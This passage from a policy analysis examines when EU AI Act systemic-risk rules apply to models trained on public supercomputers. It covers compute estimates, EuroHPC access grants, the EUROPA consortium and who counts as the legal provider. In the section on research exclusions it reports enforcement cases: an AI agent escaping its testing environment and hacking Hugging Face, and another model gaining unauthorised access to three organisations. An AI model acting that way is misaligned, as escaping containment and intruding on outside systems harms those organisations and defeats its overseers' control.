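The earlier announcement has the same problem. In October 2025, when both Argonne machines were due to have Blackwell chips, Nvidia (2025) put the combined "AI performance" of Solstice and Equinox at 2,200 exaflops. That is 20 × 10^15 operations per second for each of the 110,000 chips, eight times their dense 16-bit speed. Buck also described Solstice as five times larger than the whole TOP500 list. But that list is based on 64-bit arithmetic, in which 100,000 Rubin chips have a total peak of only 3.3 exaflops.

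The most realistic row of the table depends on the number format developers use for training. Meta used a 16-bit format for Llama 3.1 but moved to 8-bit for Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model it described in 2025. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit and kept the more sensitive steps in higher precision. Training in 4-bit is newer. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit and got results close to those of an 8-bit run. By the 6 · P · D formula, training the 4-bit model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-fourteenth of the EU threshold.

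Developers get less from the smaller formats than the peak speeds suggest, because the chips still have to wait for data. DeepSeek's pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That implies about 340 × 10^12 operations per second per chip, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reported 390 × 10^12 per chip for Behemoth, or about 20% of peak if the chips were H100s. Neither speed exceeded the 400 × 10^12 per chip that Meta had achieved with 16-bit numbers on its 16,384-chip cluster.

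Rubin chips should benefit more from 8-bit training than H100s, because their 8-bit peak is over four times their 16-bit peak, while the H100's is twice. At 20% of the 8-bit peak, Solstice would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 8 hours and 10^26 in just over 3 days. A medium-scale gigafactory with 3,400 Rubins would reach 10^25 in about 10 days, instead of 21 in 16-bit. This is slightly faster than 25,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, so EuroHPC JU's conversion is a reasonable guide for developers who train in 8-bit.

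These 8-bit times could still be too short. A Rubin chip has nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but reads from memory only about 5.7 times as fast, so it may spend more time waiting for data. Nvidia nonetheless projects that Vera Rubin systems will train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter as many chips as its Blackwell-based GB200 systems. Rubin's peak 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times Blackwell's, so most of that gain would have to come from smaller number formats and other improvements.

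The Commission counts every operation equally towards the EU threshold, whatever its precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training, with the same model and data, uses the same total compute but reaches it sooner.

The switch does make the hardware formula easier to misuse, because H and U have to refer to the same number format. For DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit peak with 17% utilisation and the 16-bit peak with 35% both give the right total, but combining the 8-bit peak with 35% would double the estimate. With Rubin chips, the same mistake would make the estimate more than four times too high, so a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to exceed the EU threshold.

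## How much of a public machine could one project use?

One project could use about a third of a gigafactory if the EU and the host country paid as much as the rules allow and gave that project all the computing time they bought. At a newly opened medium-scale site, it would then reach 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks and 10^26 in almost a year. The largest grants on Europe's existing machines already provide about as much compute as a 10^25 FLOP run requires, but the projects that won them have mostly trained much smaller models.

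The times for whole machines are therefore a lower bound. A project with a third of the chips takes three times as long, plus the time it spends waiting in a queue.

### The public share of a gigafactory

Under the Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation, the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or buys access time of the same value in advance. The participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. Each public funder gets access time in proportion to its payment.

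EuroHPC JU's guidance for governments, written before the call for bids, also capped the national contribution at 17%. If both contributions are at the maximum, the public share of computing time is 34% for five years. The percentages apply to the cost of chips, storage, networks and rack cooling but not the building, so the public pays much less than a third of the whole project's cost for about a third of the computing time.

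The table gives the times for different shares of a site, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation. With Rubin chips and 16-bit numbers, the times could be up to 80% longer.

| Share of the site | 25,000 H100s: time to 10^25 | 25,000 H100s: time to 10^26 | 100,000 H100s: time to 10^25 | 100,000 H100s: time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12 days | 117 days | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Two thirds (commercial share) | 18 days | 176 days | 4.4 days | 44 days |
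| One third (maximum public share) | 35 days | 351 days | 9 days | 88 days |
| 17% (maximum EU share) | 69 days | 688 days | 17 days | 172 days |

The public share could easily be smaller than a third at first. If a medium-scale site's opening phase costs a third of the €4–5 billion total, the €200 million of assured public money would cover 12–15% of that phase. The public share of computing time would be somewhat higher, since the cost of the building doesn't count towards it, but a training run using 12–15% of the machine would take 11 to 14 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

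The EU and the states also manage their time separately. A project that wanted the full third would have to persuade both.

Capacity is less of an obstacle than these percentages suggest, because a share of time can be taken as days on the whole machine instead of a fixed share of the chips every day. A public allowance of a third of a site's year is about 122 days of the whole machine. A run to 10^25 FLOP takes 12 days on 25,000 H100s, or roughly a tenth of that allowance, and less than 3 days on 100,000 H100s. A run to 10^26 FLOP would use nearly the whole year's allowance at the smaller site and about a quarter of it at the larger one.

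Politics would partly determine whether public funders concentrate their time like this. The regulation lets EuroHPC JU's governing board write special access rules for projects it considers strategic, and give free time to developers of open frontier models who win an EU-wide competition. But the board must also reserve time for EU-funded research, and must step in if the balance between types of user differs greatly from demand. Demand will be high, because public bodies and smaller companies can use the EU's time for free. A five-week run by one project would be much easier to defend than a year-long one.

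A private customer has a simpler route, because at least two thirds of the site's time belongs to the consortium, which can sell it by contract without a scientific competition. A company that rented all of that time would reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days at a newly opened medium-scale site and in 4.4 days at a site with 100,000 H100s. It would not need an unusual amount of money. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a listing on a site for grant applicants, values European computing grants at roughly $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 7.0 million GPU-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million, and a run to 10^26 would cost about $210 million.

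### How European centres allocate time today

EuroHPC JU has several access modes for projects of different sizes. Playground mode gives beginners and small companies a quick trial. Fast Lane, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days. That allocation is less than 1% of the GPU-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

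Companies that need more can apply for Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year. The maximum allocation depends on the machine. For MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona with 4,480 H100s, Granted lists limits of 4,644,864 GPU-hours per project and 339,000 per month. Twelve months at the monthly limit comes to only 4.07 million, less than the project limit. Both totals are well below 7.0 million GPU-hours, which would take almost 21 months at 339,000 a month.

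Universities and public bodies have a separate access mode for AI research, with six-month allocations. The route most likely to support a very large run is Extreme Scale access, which is open to science, industry and public administrations. EuroHPC JU ranks the proposals by peer review and grants access for one year. There were two application deadlines in 2026, and successful applicants may wait up to six months after a deadline before they can start. That is a long delay for a team trying to build a competitive model, but it gives the computing centre time to ask what the team plans to train.

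All these projects compete with one another and with ordinary science. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists more than 40 eligible countries for the older machines, and access is free. Granted reported that MareNostrum 5 and LUMI, a large machine in Finland, had stopped accepting new Large Scale projects because demand was so high. A 2024 competition for start-ups drew 94 proposals. According to LUMI's *AI Grand Challenge winners*, the four winners shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. That is an average of 2 million each, on chips slower than H100s.

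Shared machines also usually limit a single job to a day or two, so that other users get a turn. A developer can still complete a long training run by saving a checkpoint and continuing in the next job, but that job may have to wait. If it waits eight hours after every 24 hours of training, the run takes a third longer. A centre can avoid these delays by reserving a block of chips for one project, and in practice a run of this size would need such a reservation.

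### The American routes

In the United States, INCITE is the main open competition for time on DOE's largest scientific machines, including Aurora. The competition is annual and peer-reviewed, and it distributes up to 60% of the machines' time. It awards time in node-hours rather than GPU-hours, and each Aurora node has six AI chips. At 40% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP training run on Aurora would take about 1.4 million node-hours. Awards have typically been in the hundreds of thousands of node-hours, so such a run would need an unusually large award.

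Aurora has ample capacity, since 1.4 million node-hours is only about 1.5% of what it can supply in a year. Each project's share is limited because the machine is divided among many scientific projects, though DOE could decide to divide it less evenly.

The Genesis Mission makes it more likely that one project could get a large share of a public machine. The executive order behind it has the Secretary of Energy set priorities, so DOE could probably assign a large block of time to one model without an open competition. How DOE, Nvidia and Oracle will split Solstice is still unknown, but a project would not need much of the machine to reach the legal thresholds. With the Blackwell chips first announced, a tenth of Solstice would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. That tenth would be as fast as all of Equinox, and no European grant has come close to providing that much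 computing power.

### The largest awards so far

At least one European project has already received more than 7.0 million GPU-hours. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS announced in *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) that EuroLingua-GPT, its project with the research centre AI Sweden, had won 8.8 million hours on MareNostrum 5's H100s. The allocation ran from May 2024 to April 2025 and was equivalent to about 1,000 chips running all year, or 22% of the machine.

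At 40% utilisation, 8.8 million H100-hours gives 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, so the award was large enough to train a model above the EU threshold. At the 20% that Apertus implies, it gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT*, the team planned to use the time to study data quality, work out scaling laws for multilingual models and test fine-tuning methods, as well as to train a model with 180 billion parameters. To cross 10^25 FLOP, that model would have needed about 9.3 trillion tokens and most of the award.

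The largest award by raw hours went to OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, research centres and companies building open language models. In December 2025, the group announced that it had received over 10 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). This was the first time EuroHPC JU had granted an AI project "strategic access" across several centres.

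OpenEuroLLM's ten million hours may provide less compute than 7.0 million H100 hours, because LUMI and Leonardo have older chips. If all the hours were on Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor, they would provide about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If they were all on H100s, they would provide 1.4 × 10^25. The real figure is somewhere between, but OpenEuroLLM has not given a breakdown of the hours. It would also be difficult to use all the hours for one model, because the machines are in four countries.

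| Award | GPU-hours | Chips | Maximum compute at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua-GPT, 2024–25 | 8.8 million | H100 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |
| OpenEuroLLM, from December 2025 | Over 10 million | Mixed, on four machines | About 0.45–1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Large Scale access, MareNostrum 5, 12 months at the monthly cap | 4.07 million | H100 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Average winner of the 2024 start-up competition | 2 million | AMD MI250X or Nvidia A100 | About 1 × 10^24 FLOP |

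These are upper limits for a single model, because teams normally spend part of their computing time on small experiments, failed runs and tests, especially when training at a new scale.

### What projects have trained on public machines

Apertus, which used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still appears to be the largest openly documented language model trained on a public machine. Its training took an estimated 90 days on 4,096 of Alps's chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the size of the EuroLingua award.

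Apertus also shows that one project can get a large part of a public machine. It used 38% of Alps's chips, slightly more than the maximum public share of a gigafactory. But the institutions that developed Apertus included the university that owns Alps and the centre that runs it, so they were allocating time to their own project. An outside team would probably find it harder to get that much of the machine.

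The European projects of 2026 are smaller. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude and a later run with 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion model would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 used. EuroLLM-22B, another group's open model trained on EuroHPC machines, would need 76 trillion. Neither project is likely to have come near the threshold.

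### The EU's frontier-model competition

The EU is now trying to train a much larger model on its existing machines. In February 2026, it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with a single winner. The terms in the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) required a general-purpose model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The prize was up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, on one or more machines suited to AI.

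The winner must release the model's weights (its trained parameters) and architecture openly and comply with the AI Act, according to CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo (*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, 2026). A company under European control had to lead each bid, and applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. These requirements must have excluded most university groups and start-ups.

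In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Fraunhofer IAIS, which co-led EuroLingua-GPT, is one of the partners. The consortium's model is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from October, gives the model's planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its release date as 2027.

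There is little public evidence of progress on the large model. In October, Domyn released a small model, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters. Domyn used Leonardo to train it on 13 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the EU threshold.

### Would EUROPA cross 10^25?

Neither the Commission nor Domyn (2026) converted the 2.5% into GPU-hours when announcing the award, but the size of the machines allows a rough estimate. JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 together are as fast as roughly 37,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and the smaller EuroHPC machines bring the total to about 40,000. On that estimate, 2.5% is 1,000 H100s for a year, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that gives about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold.

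This total could easily fall below 10^25 FLOP. To stay above it, the project would have to use nearly all its hours on one model and keep utilisation above 32%. The award is also "up to" 2.5%, so it could be smaller, and the percentage might refer only to the EU's own share of the machines, which is about half on the largest ones. In that case the maximum would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. New machines could raise the total if they open during the award.

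EUROPA's planned design also suggests that its training compute will fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission encouraged applicants to build mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If EUROPA used the same share as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5%, it would use about 28 billion of its 500 billion parameters per token and need 60 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, compared with 3.3 trillion if it used them all. If it trained on 13 trillion tokens, like Domyn Edge, it would reach the threshold only by using about 128 billion parameters per token, or a quarter of the model, which would be unusually high for a recent design.

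On the public grant alone, EUROPA is more likely to finish below 10^25 FLOP than above it. Domyn's own supercomputer could change that. Colosseum, in southern Italy, has 80 Nvidia GB200 systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*. Each system has 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 5,760. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, the chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days without any public machine. Domyn raised about $1.1 billion in 2026, mostly in loans, to expand Colosseum.

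Domyn did not say in its June announcement that it would use Colosseum for EUROPA. If it did use Colosseum, the compute from both machines would count towards the same total under the AI Act. A public grant of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would leave the project 4 × 10^24 FLOP short of the Act's 10^25 threshold, and Colosseum could supply that in about eight days.

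## When do the EU's systemic-risk rules apply to a publicly trained model?

The rules apply to a general-purpose model that has been put on the EU market, if its training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP or the Commission has designated it. They apply even if the model is publicly funded or given away for free. Public projects are most likely to fall outside the rules because their models never reach the market, or because one of the Act's exclusions for research and national security applies.

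The table gives the likely result for seven public runs, all above 10^25 FLOP.

| Public run | Do the rules apply? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A weather service trains a climate model | No | The model is not general-purpose |
| A company-led consortium releases a language model for free | Yes | A free release can still be commercial |
| A university posts a language model's weights for free download | Probably | Whether the university is acting commercially |
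| A ministry uses its own model to assess benefit claims | Yes, on the Commission's reading | The use affects people's rights |
| A ministry uses its own model only to summarise internal papers | Unclear | The Act's preamble points both ways |
| A laboratory publishes a paper and keeps the weights | Probably not | Nobody else receives the model |
| A defence ministry uses a model only for military purposes | Probably not | The exclusion covers AI systems but does not mention models |

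Most of these answers rest on the European Commission's guidelines. Mayer Brown gives their date as both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. No revised version appears to have replaced that text.

### Is the model general-purpose?

The European Commission gives a weather or physics model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model outside the rules. A much larger one would also be outside them, because it would still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. A weather service could train one on all of JUPITER for a year, using about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, without taking on any of these duties.

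Scientific models that also generate text are harder to classify. The Commission regards language as the ability that lets a model do the widest range of tasks, and it counts computer code as text. A model that could only extract chemical formulas from papers would probably be too narrow to count as general-purpose, like the speech-transcription model in the guidelines. One that could answer chemistry questions, write code and plan experiments would almost certainly count. The guidelines have no example of a model that is versatile within a single science.

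### Has it passed 10^25 FLOP, or has the Commission designated it?

A project can use more than 10^25 FLOP without producing a model above the threshold, because the Commission does not count exploratory research, diagnostic tests or failed experiments with synthetic data. EuroLingua-GPT's work on data quality and scaling laws, for instance, would probably not have counted towards the total for its final model. But a team that generates private synthetic data must count all the compute it used to do so. If it generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

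A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk without any decision by the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel already has a chair and vice-chair, according to Uuk. The criteria for designation include the model's size, number of users, autonomy and use of tools.

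EUROPA could therefore finish training at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and still come under the rules if it proved unusually capable or many businesses adopted it. The Commission does not expect the provider of a model below the threshold to follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated that model. A designated model's provider must comply as soon as the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

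The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to report it. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider risks a fine.

The Commission does not seem to have formally designated any model. Its FAQ on the guidelines named none as of April 2026, and it does not appear to have announced one since. The largest commercial models don't need a designation, because their compute brings them under the rules automatically.

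### Is the model on the EU market?

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The Commission's examples include offering the model through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's computers and uploading it to a public repository. The provider's location does not matter, so a Swiss university or a US national laboratory that offers a model for download in the EU is in the same position as a German institute that does so.

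The EU's systemic-risk rules appear to apply to a university that trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and posts the weights for anyone to download. The Commission lists uploading a model to a repository as an example of placing it on the market. The Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the models are classed as posing systemic risk. Lawmakers would have had little need for the exemption or its exception if free releases were outside the Act.

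The university's best counterargument is that it is not engaged in a commercial activity. The guidelines don't explain what that term means for a university, but they refer to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general manual on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit body can act commercially, depending on what products it supplies, how regularly and with what intent. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally do not count as commercial. In its separate answers on the Act, the Commission says only that an open-source release "can" be a placing on the market.

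A university that released a new version of its model every few months and developed it with industrial partners would look commercial on those criteria, much more so than one that released a model once to accompany a research paper. Most large European projects are closer to the first case, since OpenEuroLLM includes companies and a company leads EUROPA. The guidelines do not explain whether a consortium supplies a model when one partner passes the weights to another.

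The Commission treats some internal use of a model as placing it on the market, even if the model is never supplied to anyone else. This applies at least when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. A ministry that used its own model to assess benefit claims or visa applications would meet that test. Andrš (2026) similarly warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not guarantee that it is out of scope.

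It is unclear whether the rules apply if the ministry only summarises its own internal papers. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models that their owners use for purely internal processes of this kind, but then adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Taken literally, that addition would cover any internal use of a model above 10^25 FLOP, but the guidelines do not discuss it. A recital cannot create a duty that the Act's articles lack, and the articles bind only providers that place models on the market. A ministry could go further and argue that its internal work is never a commercial activity, even when it affects people's rights. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on either point.

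### Does a research exclusion apply?

A laboratory that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, publishes a paper about it and keeps the weights on its own servers probably has no duties under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market.

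The laboratory's position is weaker if it might release the model later. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. It also expects providers to report a systemic-risk model as soon as they know it will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes models still in development.

The guidelines' transitional rules suggest a way to reconcile them. In those rules, the Commission expects reports from providers that are training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market". On that basis, a laboratory would have duties during training if it plans a release, but not if it has ruled one out. The guidelines don't cover a laboratory that has not decided, which is probably common in research.

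The same boundary is at issue in the Commission's first major enforcement case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

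Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, described a similar incident during a cybersecurity test of Google's Gemini. If the Commission establishes that the Act covers models in testing, a public laboratory could no longer be sure that an unreleased model was out of scope. It would still have a better defence than OpenAI or Anthropic if it had never put any model on the EU market.

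Another exclusion, in Article 2(6), can apply even after a model is released. It covers AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model doesn't qualify just because scientists built it or because it ran on a research computer. A general language model whose licence allows any use would have trouble meeting the test, because businesses could use it as freely as researchers.

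A university could strengthen its claim to the research exemption by limiting the licence to research. The Commission does not accept research-only licences as free and open-source, so a university whose model was below 10^25 FLOP would lose the Act's relief for open-source models. Models above 10^25 FLOP do not get that relief under any licence. The university would still have to show that research was the only reason it developed the model. EUROPA could hardly do so, since it must release its model openly and is supposed to serve European industry as well as science.

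The Commission has not yet explained in detail where the research exclusions end. Interoperable Europe, an EU site for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked for more guidance on using them in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and medical product development. Under a recital reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, even a project that qualifies should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, which is far less demanding than the systemic-risk duties.

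### Does the security exclusion apply?

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it can cover a university or company working for a defence ministry.

The provision refers to AI systems, which are complete products such as a chatbot, but not to the models inside them, while the research exclusion names both. This leaves some doubt about whether the provision covers a defence ministry's general-purpose model, and the guidelines do not address the question. The ministry has two other arguments: the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and a classified model is unlikely to be on the market.

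The word "exclusively" matters more for a gigafactory, where military and civilian users could share a model. If a defence ministry and a hospital both used the same model, the hospital's use would bring the model back under the Act. A public funder therefore cannot exempt a general-purpose model from the rules by supplying it to one military customer.

### How can a provider contest the classification?

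When reporting a model that has crossed 10^25 FLOP, a provider can argue to the Commission that the model should not count as a systemic-risk model, but the burden of proof is on the provider. The argument should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit other details that affect capabilities, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data.

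The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. If EUROPA used its whole public grant and reached 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have about a third of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. EUROPA would then have a good case unless it performed unusually well for its compute.

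A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The guidelines give no example of a reason that would succeed, but they do not accept safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, as one. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can count its safeguards towards its safety duties once the rules apply. The Commission's position makes particular sense for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can often remove the safeguards.

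The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must report the model again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. A public team would therefore need its safety arrangements in place before it knew whether the Commission would require them.

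### What can the Commission do to enforce the rules?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce risks and restrict access to models. It can also withdraw a model from the market or recall it. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

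A university could be fined up to €15 million (or 3% of turnover, if that is higher), which is close to the roughly $21 million that the computing time for a 10^25 FLOP run might cost. The Commission can reduce a fine if the provider has followed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It has also promised to take account of the difficulties of first-time providers of systemic-risk models, but only for models that they had trained or were already planning in August 2025, six months before EUROPA's competition opened.

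The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could be useful for public projects, because many people at universities and computing centres may know about a large training run.

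The Commission's capacity to check models itself is limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. They would have to cover public models as well as those of OpenAI, Google and the other large companies. The power of recall is also of little use against an open-weight model, because the Commission can order the provider to take down the weights but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

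## Who is the legally responsible provider of a model trained on EuroHPC compute?

The provider has to carry out the AI Act's duties and pay any fine. For a model trained on a EuroHPC machine, the provider will normally be the university or company that trained and released it, or the coordinator if a consortium did. EuroHPC JU, the computing centre and the public funders normally have no provider duties, even if they paid for all the computing.

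Legal responsibility is hardest to assign when a consortium develops the model, because the consortium's members can be spread over many countries and the consortium may stop existing while people are still downloading the model.

### What makes someone a provider?

Article 3(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as one that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be a person, a company, or a "public authority, agency or other body", so a ministry can qualify.

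A centre that only supplies computing power meets neither condition. If it gives a university 8 million GPU-hours, it has not developed the university's model and does not release the model under its own name. Suppliers of computing power are also outside the Act's wider category of "operators", which includes importers, distributors and organisations that use AI systems. When the European Union amended the Act's definitions in July 2026, it left the definition of a provider unchanged.

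An example in the European Commission's guidelines supports this reading. In it, a developer that uploads a model to another organisation's repository is the provider. A centre that only supplied the chips is even less involved in the release than the repository.

Computing centres often help with the training too, for example by adapting a team's code to the machine. This help should not make the centre a provider, because the guidelines treat development work done on a provider's behalf as part of the lifecycle of the provider's own model. Owning the hardware should make no difference either, so EuroHPC JU would not become the developer of its users' models if it owned part of a gigafactory's computers.

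| Candidate | Is it the provider? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| University whose team trained the model | Yes, if it releases the model under its own name | It trained the model for someone else |
| Consortium coordinator | Usually | The consortium is a body that releases the model itself |
| Hosting entity | No | It trains and releases its own model |
| EuroHPC JU | No | It commissions a model and releases it under its own name |
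| Commission or ministry that paid | Usually not | It commissions a model and releases it under its own name |
| Company that later releases the model | Depends | Who the model was developed for, and whether it was already on the market |

A research team is rarely a legal entity, so the duties would normally fall on the university that employs its members. But the Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, so a professor who released a model from a personal account, without the university's involvement, could be the provider.

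Whether a company that releases a university's model is its provider depends on how the company got it. If the university trained the model on the company's behalf, the company is the provider. If the university trained it independently and supplied it to the company, the guidelines suggest that the university is the provider, because supplying the model may already have placed it on the market. If the university had already published the weights, a company that offers the model unchanged is only redistributing it.

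### OpenEuroLLM and the consortium rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, if several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then places it on the market, the provider is "usually" the coordinator. The consortium itself might be the provider, depending on the case.

The OpenEuroLLM project, for example, has 20 partners, some of them computing centres. *OpenEuroLLM*, a page by ÚFAL, the Charles University institute taking part, lists Jan Hajič of that university as coordinator and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI as co-lead. Charles University also calls itself the main coordinator, so under the Commission's usual rule this public university in Prague would be the provider.

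Most of the other evidence is consistent with that but does not settle the question. OpenEuroLLM presents its models under the project's name, which belongs to the group rather than to the university. According to the project's site, an engineer at SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, works on training the models. The coordinator could therefore be responsible for a model that other partners' staff trained on machines in other countries.

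The grant documents are even less helpful on ownership. OpenEuroLLM's funding appears to come from a 2024 call. EuroAccess' *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024) summarises the call, which offered up to €25 million to scale up an existing European model and release it as open source. The call document, the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), refers applicants to the EU's model grant agreement. Under that standard agreement, the project partners own the results rather than the Commission, and they may jointly own a model they train together.

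Ownership does not determine who the provider is, because Article 3(3) does not mention it. Control of the weights is more useful evidence, since whoever has it can decide whether and when to release the model. If Charles University controls the weights and approves the release, it is clearly the best candidate. If each partner can publish the model independently, the first to do so could have a strong claim to be the provider.

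One OpenEuroLLM partner, the Alliance for Language Technologies EDIC (ALT-EDIC), could offer a simpler solution. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, also a partner, lists it among the project's members. An EDIC, or European digital infrastructure consortium, is a body that EU countries can set up for joint digital projects. Unlike an ordinary group of grant partners, it has its own legal personality. If OpenEuroLLM had ALT-EDIC release the final models under ALT-EDIC's name, a single organisation that could outlast the project would be responsible for them.

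Who counts as the provider matters even for OpenEuroLLM's models, which are probably far below 10^25 FLOP. Its 9-billion-parameter model, Prelude, would pass the Commission's 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models after about 1.9 trillion training tokens, which is modest by current standards. The provider would then have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the Act requires both even for open-source models.

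### A start-up with free computing time

A start-up that trains a model on free EuroHPC compute and releases it under its own name is the provider, just as it would be if it had rented the chips from Amazon. Using free compute does not transfer any responsibility to EuroHPC JU, and all of the compute counts towards the threshold.

Suppose instead that the start-up's only customer is a large software company that sells the model under its own brand. If the customer ordered the model before training and the start-up built it on the customer's behalf, the customer is the provider. If the start-up built the model independently and licensed it afterwards, the start-up is probably the provider, even though the public never sees its name. The two arrangements could look identical to users, so the regulator would need to see the contract.

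The Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation also opens access to users from countries associated with certain EU programmes, so some start-ups with access will be outside the EU. Such a start-up would need an authorised representative in the EU before placing a systemic-risk model on the market there. The representative carries out duties on the start-up's behalf, but the start-up remains the provider.

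### A model chosen in an EU competition

Domyn, which leads the consortium, is the most likely provider for EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. It is a legal entity and, as an AI company, is better placed than most universities to take on a provider's duties. Its partner Fraunhofer would not become a second provider just by helping to train the model.

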